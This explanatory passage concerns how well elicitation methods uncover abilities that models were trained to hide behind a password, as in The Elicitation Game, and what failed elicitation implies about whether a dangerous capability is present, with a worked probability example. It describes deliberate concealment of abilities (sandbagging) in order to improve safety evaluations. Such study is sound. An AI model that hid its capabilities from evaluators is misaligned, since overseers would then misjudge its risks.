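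It helps to know how well each method brings out abilities that a model definitely has. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best and worked examples did fairly well, but adding a signal to the model's internal activity was ineffective. Hahm and colleagues did succeed with that last method, bringing out the second trait in up to 60% to 90% of responses, so its failure on one model is weak evidence that it will fail on another.

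Suppose a method finds a hidden ability 80% of the time when there is one, and a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that the model has the ability or lacks it. After the method fails, the probability that the ability is there falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If a second, equally good method also failed, but for unrelated reasons, the probability that the model has the ability would fall to about 4%. In practice, the two methods may well fail for the same reason, so the probability would be higher. Repeated failures can make an ability unlikely, but the probability never reaches zero because nobody can try every prompt, example and training method.

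AI companies face this problem when they argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that a company's failure to cause harm with a model is weak reassurance, because an outsider may put in much more effort. They therefore give testers advantages when testing safeguards, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Hofstätter and colleagues add that people have sometimes brought out new abilities in models long after their release. Any claim that a model can't do something should therefore state which methods the researchers tried, how much effort they spent on each, and when.
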